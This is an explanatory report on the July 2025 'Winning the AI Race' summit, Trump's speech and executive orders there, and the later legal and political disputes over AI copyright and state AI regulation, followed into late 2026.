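# The "Winning the AI Race" summit of July 23, 2025 and Trump's speech there

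## The summit: its hosts, its speakers and what was signed

On July 23, 2025, the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted "Winning the AI Race," a half-day summit on artificial intelligence at the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington. President Donald Trump gave the closing speech. He presented "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan," a 28-page policy document that the White House had released a few hours earlier, and signed three executive orders. He also took positions in existing disputes over whether AI companies must pay for the copyrighted works used to train their models, whether states may regulate AI, and how the United States should compete with China.

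### From Biden's order to the plan

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence." At the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser (or "czar") on AI and cryptocurrency, said the policy was to make America "the world capital in artificial intelligence," Axios (2025) reported.

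The January order's main effect was to commission a plan, due within 180 days, and to put three officials in charge of it: the president's science adviser, the AI and crypto czar, and the national security adviser (Fox News, 2025). According to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, Sacks produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, told the summit that his office did much of the groundwork. It asked the public what the plan should contain and got more than 10,000 responses, some of them from Hollywood actors, then consulted the agencies whose work involves AI. He wanted steps that the government could finish in six to nine months, according to Speak's *Winning the AI Race*, a machine transcript of the opening sessions.

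The plan has more than 90 recommendations under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The recommendations have no legal force, so agencies can ignore them without breaking any rule, and companies and state governments have no obligation to follow them. Executive orders, by contrast, bind agencies when they fall within the powers that the Constitution and Congress give the president. Each recommendation needs a further act, such as an order, regulation, contract or statute, before it changes anything.

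### The hosts, and the adviser who was one of them

All-In is a business and technology podcast hosted by four investors, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg and Sacks. Trump went on the show as a candidate in 2024, and Sacks held a fundraiser for him in San Francisco that year. Sacks said on stage that the podcast appearance led to his government job.

The Hill and Valley Forum, named for Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley, brings lawmakers together with technology founders and investors. On its website, the forum describes its beginnings as an "experiment in bridging two worlds." Its co-founders are Jacob Helberg, Delian Asparouhov of the venture firm Founders Fund and Christian Garrett of 137 Ventures. Helberg was also Trump's nominee for an under secretary's post at the State Department, according to the organizers' announcement, reprinted in Whom You Know's *President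 Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025).

Sacks had helped write the plan, co-hosted the podcast that staged its launch, and questioned his government colleagues about it in front of an audience. He had also stayed in the investment business while serving as a "special government employee," a status that lets people work for the federal government for a limited number of days a year without giving up their private careers.

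On November 30, 2025, the New York Times published an investigation of this arrangement, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). Five reporters reviewed hundreds of David Sacks's investments, most of them made through his firm, Craft Ventures. They concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role. Fortune (2025) quoted that finding along with his denial. The reporters also found that he still held at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI. The consumer group Public Citizen cited that number in its call for him to resign, *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*.

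The Times reported that All-In had asked potential sponsors of the summit for $1 million each, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had intervened to stop the podcast from being the sole host. Coverage from July is consistent with the claim about Wiles but doesn't prove it. On July 15 Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Outline AI Priorities in Speech Asserting US Edge* (2025), citing an unnamed administration official, named Sacks and his cohosts as the organizers. Two days later Axios (2025) listed the Hill and Valley Forum as well. The episode notes to All-In Podcast's *Winning the AI Race Part 1* thank two partners, the New York Stock Exchange and Visa, but give no sums. Jeffrey Sprecher, the chief executive of the exchange's parent company, is married to Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration and spoke at the summit. Trump greeted Sprecher from the stage.

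Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said its anecdotes did not support its headline. His lawyers, from the defamation firm Clare Locke, accused the paper of ignoring facts that contradicted its story. A White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with potential conflicts and was an asset to the president's agenda. Dozens of friends in the technology industry defended him on X.

Much of that exchange was about Sacks's character, but the legal question is narrower. Federal criminal law bars officials from taking part in matters in which they have a financial stake, whatever their motives, unless the government grants a waiver. Sacks had waivers, but Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called them "sham ethics waivers" in an interview that Michigan Public (2025) carried, because in her view they lacked any rigorous, objective analysis. If she is right, his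 defenders are correct that he followed the rules, but this doesn't help his case much, since the waiver is the step at which somebody is supposed to weigh his holdings against the public interest.

### The program

Calacanis said the hosts had put the event together in a couple of weeks. All-In later released five recordings of it, which give the full list of speakers.

| Recording | Speakers |
|---|---|
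| 1 | Michael Kratsios; Chris Power (Hadrian, manufacturing); Jake Loosararian (Gecko Robotics); Shyam Sankar (Palantir, software); Paul Buchheit (Y Combinator, startup investing); Kelly Loeffler |
| 2 | Vice President JD Vance |
| 3 | James Litinsky (MP Materials, rare earths); Lisa Su (AMD, chips); Chase Lochmiller (Crusoe, data centers); Jensen Huang (Nvidia, chips) |
| 4 | Scott Bessent (Treasury); Doug Burgum (Interior); Chris Wright (Energy); Howard Lutnick (Commerce) |
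| 5 | President Trump |

Jobs came up in nearly every conversation. Friedberg said in the opening minutes that the press was wrong to describe AI as destroying jobs, and that he hoped the day would show the opposite. Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said new technicians at a Panasonic battery plant used to need three years of training, but former casino workers using an AI assistant now needed only three months. Palantir sells such software. Loeffler said that under Biden, small businesses could not spend government-backed loans on AI, and that she had had the rules changed to allow it.

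Vance came closest to making an economic argument when Calacanis asked him who would be responsible if machines displaced drivers and factory workers. Vance reasoned that if robots were taking everyone's jobs, output per worker would be rising fast, but it was flat. He concluded that America had too little technology, and recalled that the number of bank tellers had grown after the cash machine arrived. This is a fair reading of the years before 2025 but little guide to the years after, because a technology can't raise productivity or eliminate jobs until firms have adopted it. Vance did admit to one worry, recorded at some length in *Winning the AI Race*, Speak's transcript of the interview. He said large technology firms, including Microsoft, were laying off thousands of people while applying for visas to bring in workers from abroad.

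Huang was less reassuring about jobs than his hosts. He said that AI was creating jobs at Nvidia, where every software engineer used it, but that some occupations would disappear and that people who did not use AI would lose their jobs to people who did. When Palihapitiya asked what advantage America had that other countries lacked, Huang answered President Trump, citing his early interest in AI and energy. Nvidia needed the administration's permission to sell its AI chips in China at the time, so the compliment is probably not reliable evidence of Huang's considered judgment.

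Su estimated the added cost of making chips in the United States, one of the administration's aims. AMD had received its first chips from the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors. According to Speak's *Winning the AI Race Part 3*, she said these chips would cost between 5 and 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan, while the share of usable chips on each wafer was about the same. She thought a secure supply was worth the extra cost.

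Kratsios said the administration did not want a general AI law because AI would end up inside drones, cars and medical devices, and the agencies that already regulate those products would deal with it there. The cabinet secretaries spoke mostly about money and electricity. Bessent estimated that the largest technology companies were spending about $300 billion a year on AI, or 1 percent of the economy, and he hoped that the building boom would lead to a productivity boom in 2026. Wright said that American power plants with 100 gigawatts of capacity were due to close by 2030 and that the administration was stopping most of the closures (Speak, *Winning the AI Race Part 4*).

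### The speech

Trump began speaking at 5:21 p.m., according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025). He spoke for just over 54 minutes, according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025).

Much of the speech had nothing to do with AI. In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, Trump opens with a trade deal he had just made with Japan, then moves on to tariffs, the 2024 election and NATO, thanking people in the room in between. He told Huang, who was present, that he had once thought of breaking up Nvidia, which he had never heard of at the time, until advisers explained how hard it would be for anyone to catch up with it. He turned to AI as a subject after about sixteen minutes, and began by saying that he disliked the name. "I don't like anything that's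 artificial," he said. He proposed changing the name, insisted that he meant it, and suggested that AI was really "genius". He later digressed to immigration, coal and transgender athletes.

In the parts of the speech on AI, Trump first said that winning would take a common-sense approach to intellectual property and a single federal standard in place of fifty state ones. He then announced "the pillars of the strategy" and went through three of them: building infrastructure, getting the world to run on American technology, and "getting rid of woke." These three match the orders he was about to sign, not the plan's own pillars.

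| Pillar in the speech | Order signed | Place of the subject in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 14318, "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" | A pillar of its own |
| Exports of American AI | 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" | Part of the pillar on international diplomacy and security |
| An end to "woke" AI | 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" | One topic within the pillar on innovation |

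Sacks had described the plan on the same stage a few hours earlier and listed innovation as its first pillar. Trump replaced that pillar with a single item from it, about the political slant of chatbots, probably because his speech led up to a signing. The speech gave a poor idea of the plan's contents, which also include proposals on open models, scientific data, retraining workers, and research into how AI systems work and how they fail. Trump spent a few sentences on the dangers of AI, granting that it brought the potential "for peril as well as for progress" and concluding that America had to develop it first. At one point he also spoke as if he were about to sign the plan itself, but he signed the three orders instead.

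### What the orders instruct

The permitting order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that serve them. Agencies must look for ways to exempt these projects from full environmental review. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must speed up its permits, and the departments that control federal land must make sites available. The Commerce Department must arrange financial support for the projects, which may include loans, grants and tax incentives, although Trump had just said that private companies should make virtually all of these investments.

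Agencies acted quickly on parts of this. The day after the summit, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centers and power plants, though it had started looking for sites in the spring. In September 2025, the EPA said it would let builders start on the non-polluting parts of a site before they had an air permit.

The "woke AI" order is narrower than its title and Trump's rhetoric suggest. It applies only to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that federal agencies buy. Companies can still sell any model to other customers. A model that agencies buy must meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires it to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars its developer from building partisan judgments into its answers, and the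 order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as the leading example of a dogma to keep out. Contracts must contain these terms, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay for the removal of its system.

Trump justified the order by saying that Biden had made diversity ideology "a guiding principle of American AI development." Biden's order did include equity and civil rights among its eight principles, along with others such as safety, competition and privacy.

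The White House budget office had 120 days to tell agencies how to apply the two principles, and it issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, about three weeks late. Agencies had until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on vendors to supply documents about how they built a model and what uses they allow, and to give users a way to report answers that break the rules. These requirements are mild given the government's promise to deal only with AI of "strict impartiality," but they probably had to be, since there is no agreed test for whether a model is neutral.

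The export order tells the Commerce Department to put together and promote packages of American chips, software and models for buyers abroad.

### Reactions that day

Goldman reported that several hundred people in the auditorium stood and cheered when Vance came on stage, amid flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centers. Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint."

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave qualified support in a statement published the same day. It welcomed the sections on infrastructure, government use of AI and safety research, several of which resembled its own suggestions to Kratsios's office. It also asked for two measures that it thought were still needed from the administration, strict export controls on chips and a rule requiring the leading developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks.

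Before Trump spoke, more than 90 labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups had signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan," arguing that technology and oil lobbyists should not write the rules for AI. Public Citizen warned that households would pay for the data centers through their electricity bills. Civil liberties advocates objected to the "woke AI" order. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, argued that the government should not decide which account of reality an AI model must follow. The order's text gives him some support, since it demands neutrality but singles out one side's ideas to avoid.

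## Copyright: whether AI companies must pay for what models learn from

Copyright was the first dispute Trump took up after turning to AI, and he spent about two minutes on it. According to Rev's transcript, he began by saying that running a successful AI program while paying for every article and book it learns from is "not doable." He compared a model to a person who gains knowledge from a book without breaking copyright law or making a deal with the publisher, and said AI should be free to use the same "pool of knowledge." He argued that licensing would take thousands of contracts "for every time we use AI." He also said that China does not pay, and that Americans trying to beat it must be able to "play by the same set of rules." The one limit he kept was that "you can't copy or plagiarize an article."

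The comparison with a reader is a claim about current law, that companies owe nothing because learning is free. The points about cost and China are reasons for wanting that to be the law, and they would matter just as much if the comparison were wrong. The remark about contracts also overstates the problem, because a company would license works once for training, or for a term of years, and would not need a new contract each time somebody asked a chatbot a question.

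The plan takes no position on any of this. Publishers Weekly found that it mentions intellectual property only once, in a passage on security risks to American AI companies. After the speech, administration officials told Politico that the courts should decide. In the transcript, Trump's admission that he was saying something "unpopular" follows his call for a single federal standard and fits that subject better, though Publishers Weekly took it to be about copyright.

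### Fair use and the human reader

Copyright gives an author control over certain acts, especially copying and distributing the work, but not over reading it. Someone who reads a novel that a library has bought owes the author nothing.

To train a model, a developer first copies text by downloading or scanning it. The developer then stores the text, cleans it, converts it into numbers and runs it through the model, adjusting the model to improve its predictions of what comes next. The finished model mostly holds statistical patterns, although it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. Trump's comparison therefore reasonably describes what a model gets out of a book, but it leaves out the copies the developer made. The developer needs a legal justification for those copies, usually fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission or payment.

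Judges decide fair use case by case, weighing four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative," meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new
- the nature of the work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts
- how much of the work the user copied
- the effect on the market for the work

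AI developers usually copy whole works, and they do it to make money. Their main defense is that training is transformative, and the main argument against them is that the copying harms the market.

### Two rulings from the month before

On June 23, 2025, a month before the speech, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco accepted something very close to Trump's comparison in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit brought by three authors. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Alsup ruled on each kind of copying separately.

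Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. He reasoned that readers are not expected to pay again every time they remember a book or draw on it in their own writing, and he compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and destroyed. But he found no excuse for keeping pirated copies as a permanent library, which Anthropic had done whether or not it trained on them. In Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), Mike Masnick praised the ruling as a "somewhat nuanced path" through the subject.

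The ruling shows that Trump's comparison leaves out how the reader got the book. A person who downloads a pirated novel infringes copyright, however much they learn from it.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over its downloads, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A court can award from $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026 and calls the settlement a benchmark for companies that train on unlicensed material. That overstates its reach, because Alsup had already found the training lawful. Anthropic was paying for piracy, and the settlement gave nothing to authors whose books it had only bought and scanned.

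Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which thirteen authors had sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. He agreed that training was highly transformative, but thought Alsup had given too little weight to harm to the market for the original books. A model that has learned from novels can produce so many new ones that human novelists sell fewer books, even if no sentence in the new books copies theirs. Lawyers call this "market dilution." Chhabria expected it to defeat fair use in many cases, but ruled for Meta largely because the authors had offered almost no evidence of it.

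He also rejected the comparison to schoolchildren, saying that a child who learns to write does not become a product that anyone can use to generate countless competing books. He called it ridiculous to warn that copyright rulings would stop the technology, because companies that expected to earn billions from these models would find a way to pay for the works they needed.

These passages were not necessary to the result, so other judges can disregard them. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long argued that this kind of copying is lawful, stresses this in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026). Chhabria's objection to the comparison is still a good one, because the law came to let people learn freely from what they read when one reader could write only a limited amount.

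### Whether China pays

Trump's claim about China is probably right about what Chinese companies do, but misleading about Chinese law. Since August 2023, China's rules for generative AI services have required developers to use training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property rights. China's copyright statute has no broad fair use doctrine like the American one, and its list of exceptions does not mention AI training.

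Chinese courts had dealt mainly with what AI systems produce. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its service generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for helping users make and share Ultraman image models, but suggested that training might be permissible if it did not aim to reproduce the original works. Trump drew a similar distinction between learning and copying.

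Whether copyright law is enforced is a separate question. In a 2024 paper on one of its models, the Chinese company DeepSeek listed e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library, among its training data. Anthropic and Meta had also used pirate libraries. American companies were already operating under much the same rules as their Chinese rivals, and American courts had not yet settled whether they could continue.

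Paying would not necessarily lose the race, either. As a rough indication of scale, the Anthropic settlement equals half of one percent of the $300 billion a year that Bessent estimated the largest technology companies were spending on AI. The full bill for the industry would be much larger, because the settlement covered only some of the books that one company had copied.

### Publishers, authors, record companies and AI companies

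The argument about competition with China came from the AI industry. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had unrestricted access to data while American companies lost fair use.

Publishers had been pleased with the plan until the speech. According to Publishers Weekly, the Association of American Publishers noted earlier that day that the plan did not weaken copyright, although some technology companies had wanted it to. Maria Pallante, the association's president, argued that good AI depends on good writing, which made copyright protection and licensing "even more essential."

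Authors were angrier. A week before the summit, the novelist David Baldacci told a Senate subcommittee that when he learned an AI system could generate storylines like his, he felt as if someone had stolen everything he had ever created. At the same hearing, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused AI companies of committing the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in American history (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

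The record companies Universal, Sony and Warner sued the AI music services Suno and Udio in June 2024. By the end of 2025, Universal had settled with Udio, and Warner had settled with both services, in deals that included licenses for new products. The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 while it was suing OpenAI.

These deals are evidence against "not doable," at least for music and newspapers, where a few companies own much of the material. Trump's point is stronger for the rest of the internet. Sag notes that collective licensing can handle millions of works, as the songwriters' organization ASCAP does, but he argues that it cannot cover the billions of items used to train a leading model. The publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of that text. A company probably couldn't negotiate with every blogger and forum user, but that is not much of a reason for it to pay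 nobody.

On July 21, two days before the speech, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would do the opposite of what Trump described, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. "AI companies are robbing the American people blind," Hawley said. The bill would let people sue companies, individually or in class actions, for training AI on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent.

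### From the speech to the courtroom

The White House set out its position in a framework of recommendations for AI legislation on March 20, 2026. The administration wrote that it believed training on copyrighted material was lawful, acknowledged that others disagreed, and supported letting the courts decide. It added that Congress should do nothing that would influence their decision. This position is milder than the one in Trump's speech and close to what officials had told Politico in July 2025.

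The White House also used the framework to ask Congress to consider a system in which rights holders could bargain with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. This fits poorly with Trump's speech, in which he treated the problem of making thousands of contracts as a reason not to pay at all. Group bargaining is the standard answer to that problem. But the system would be voluntary, and AI companies would have little reason to bargain if the courts ruled that they could use the works for free.

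On September 1, 2026, the Justice Department argued for just that in a "statement of interest," a brief in which the government gives its view of a lawsuit between other parties. It filed the brief in the case The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which several other news organizations have joined, including the Chicago Tribune and Ziff Davis. The department urged Judge Sidney Stein, in New York, to find that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, and Sag both quote the brief at length, and the table compares the department's arguments with Trump's.

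| Question | Trump, July 2025 | Justice Department, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why is training lawful? | A person who reads and learns owes nothing | Copying text to learn its statistical patterns is "highly transformative" |
| Could companies pay? | No, it is "not doable" | "No position" on whether licensing is feasible |
| What about foreign rivals? | China does not pay | Companies in countries that do not consistently respect American copyright would gain an advantage |
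| Who would be hurt? | The American AI program as a whole | Also smaller developers, since only the largest companies might afford the fees |
| What about outputs? | No copying or plagiarism | A separate question from training |

In a court filing, the government's lawyers relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey* for the finding that training is transformative, but rejected the part of *Kadrey* that hurts AI companies, the theory of market dilution, as "deeply flawed." *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarizes their two reasons: a court should judge a model's outputs separately from its training, and a new work in the same genre as an old one does no harm that copyright recognizes. Copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. The two sides disagree about whether it should protect them from competition by a machine that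 needed copies of their books to compete at all.

The department took no position on feasibility, which meant giving up Trump's main claim. This also weakened its argument about foreign rivals, because the size of any disadvantage depends on what licenses would cost. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that Vivek Shah, chief executive of Ziff Davis, called the government's reasoning on this point muddled.

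The argument about smaller developers was new. Most startups could not pay $1.5 billion, as Anthropic could, so a flat fee would indeed protect the biggest companies. But fees can rise with revenue, as many radio stations' payments for music do. The department's lawyers also called licensing fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media," which sounds more like Trump's remarks about newspapers than an analysis of competition.

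The department added that costly rules would help foreign adversaries. But even if they won in New York, American companies would still face other countries' rules. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, notes that the European Union has no fair use doctrine and that its AI Act applies copyright duties to any company selling a model there, wherever the training took place.

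The Times replied that the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against the creators whose work they had stolen. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026), Times spokesman Graham James said AI and creators could both thrive if the companies paid fairly.

Stein is free to ignore the filing. Fischer and Flynn reported that it surprised the Patent and Trademark Office and the Copyright Office, the federal agencies that know the subject best. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office had concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not, and had endorsed the dilution theory. Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release, and she is still fighting the dismissal in court. In a footnote, the department's lawyers wrote that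 her understanding did not "warrant deference."

### The courts and Congress in December 2026

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it found against the AI company. Ross Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine for legal research and trained it on about 25,000 memos. Contractors had drawn many of the memos' questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the panel that this was not fair use, because Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

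The facts are awkward for Trump's rule that AI may learn as long as it does not copy. Ross lost even though its search engine had learned from the headnotes without showing them to users. The search engine answered questions with passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns.

The ruling's reach is less clear. Mills reads it as barring fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging, but the court described an "ordinary copyright case" about a direct competitor and noted that Ross's system was not generative AI. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, still thinks the reasoning should worry chatbot makers. Dave Hansen argues in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair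 use a disservice and should not have treated the headnotes as protected. The decision does not bind courts in New York or California, where the main cases against chatbot makers are.

The Times case was still waiting for a decision in early November. Both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial, and the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. OpenAI told him in October that its expert had found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. If the figure holds up, ChatGPT seldom breaks Trump's ban on copying articles, at least word for word. It would not settle the publishers' wider complaint, which covers copying articles for training and looking them up to write answers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft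 summary judgment* (2026).

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief that considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably not. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI left that brief out when it published excerpts from 20 supportive filings on October 30 and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday."

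Congress has not settled the question either. Besides the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, members of both parties have sponsored the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright holders see training records to find out whether a developer used their work. The Authors Guild and the Recording Academy support it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, has circulated a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would make companies liable for at least some training on copyrighted works. Giella lists other options for 2027, including compulsory licenses and a right for creators to opt out. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January will lapse.

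## State AI laws: the call for a single federal standard

Right after his remarks on copyright, Trump said AI needed "a single federal standard, not 50 different states regulating this industry of the future." Someone had warned him before he went on stage that this was unpopular. He told the audience he was saying it anyway because he wanted them to be successful.

Trump argued that under fifty sets of laws "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules," according to Rev's transcript. A company that sells everywhere has to satisfy every state, so he warned that one "crazy governor," or a clever one who dislikes the industry, could put it out of business. He said it might also be in litigation with "43 states at one time." He wanted a federal standard that "supersedes everybody."

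Trump said the country should have AI rules, but that they had to be "smart," and then that they had to be more brilliant than the technology itself. He gave no example of such a rule. He also said he hoped "the right guy" would be in office to supplant the states. This points to a weakness in a single federal standard, since a hostile president could do much more damage with it than a hostile governor, who controls only one state's rules.

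### The Senate's vote and the plan's funding clause

The warning about popularity was sound. On July 1, 2025, three weeks before the summit, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill," according to Engadget's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn sponsored the amendment that removed it. The count exaggerates the opposition, since supporters had little reason to hold out once they knew they would lose. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium and whom Trump greeted at the summit, also voted to remove it.

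The plan was much more cautious than the speech and did not propose a federal standard that overrides state law. Under the plan, the White House budget office would work with agencies that award AI-related funding so that they "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit awards where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission would check whether state AI rules interfere with its own work. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* also quotes the plan as saying that Washington should not interfere with states' rights "to pass prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, an allowance Trump did not make in his speech.

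Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) reports that opponents called the clause the moratorium under a different name. That is an overstatement, because a state willing to lose the money could keep its law. The clause's vagueness was a stronger objection. According to TechTarget, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said the plan left states unsure which federal funds they might lose. A legislature unsure of this might drop a bill that would not have affected its funding.

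### Does the strictest state govern everyone?

Suppose a company trains one large model and sells it in all fifty states. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. The company can't publish a safety plan only in California, and it would gain nothing by investigating the same incident on two schedules, so it will work to the 72-hour deadline. In this case Trump is right that the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the whole country.

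Suppose an employer in New York City uses the same model to screen job applicants. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers who use such tools to get an independent bias audit and notify applicants. An employer in Dallas using the model for jobs there has no obligations under that law. New York customers who need the audit may ask the developer for data, but the developer doesn't have to change what it sells in Texas. Many state AI laws work the same way, so Trump's argument hardly applies to them.

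Even for laws on developers, the argument against a patchwork of state rules is weaker than it sounds. If meeting the strictest rule satisfies every other state, the company has only one standard to follow. The remaining objection is that New York's legislators are setting rules for people who cannot vote them out. This is a serious objection, but it concerns democracy rather than differences between state laws. A patchwork does the most damage when states demand incompatible things, so that no single product can be legal everywhere, and Trump gave no example of that.

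He also applied the same reasoning to other countries, warning that companies would have to cater to "the toughest country," a problem that an American federal standard would not address.

The states replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws. In a letter of November 26, 2025, the office of Congresswoman Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed a new moratorium and argued that states can adapt quickly, citing Utah's revision of its AI law that year to deal with mental health chatbots (Office of Congresswoman Matsui, 2025). The office also described SB 53 as a framework that protects the public without slowing innovation. The point about speed is hard to dispute, since Congress had spent 2025 arguing over whether to stop the states rather than what to require of companies.

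### The precedent of California's cars

Trump said he had "just terminated" California's car emissions rules, and offered this as an example of how to deal with an overbearing state. He said the rules had cost the industry billions and made cars worse.

The Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new vehicles, but it lets California apply to the EPA for a waiver, and other states may then copy California's standards. In spring 2025 Congress passed three resolutions canceling waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. Trump signed them on June 12. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused a fast-track procedure meant for agency rules.

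The example supports Trump's argument in that carmakers had to plan for California's standards well beyond California, much as AI developers must plan for New York's deadline. But it doesn't show that a president can end state rules himself. Congress had displaced state emission standards decades earlier through the Clean Air Act, which had no equivalent for AI. Congress also made the exception for California, and in 2025 it voted to cut that exception back.

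### Another failure in Congress, then an executive order

In November 2025 Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, as Jung (2026) recounts in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Republican lawmakers were already seeking support for new language to block enforcement of state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Their leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the plan in early December after objections from both parties.

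Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence," on December 11, 2025. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also turned the plan's loose funding clause into a specific threat. States with "onerous" AI laws would be ineligible for "non-deployment" funds from BEAD, a $42 billion federal program to extend fast internet service. These funds are the money left over once a state has paid for building its networks.

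The order could not cancel any state law. A task force can only ask judges to do so, and it needs a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between the states, which is close to Trump's argument about the strictest state. The Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, but that was not enough to make the law unconstitutional. The funding threat has a different problem. Congress sets the conditions on federal money, and it had not made AI law a condition of broadband grants.

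Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) follows Butler's objections through the year. Butler is right on the basic point, but the administration didn't need to win in court to discourage legislators. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah, which had been considering their own AI bills.

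### The framework and the Federal Trade Commission

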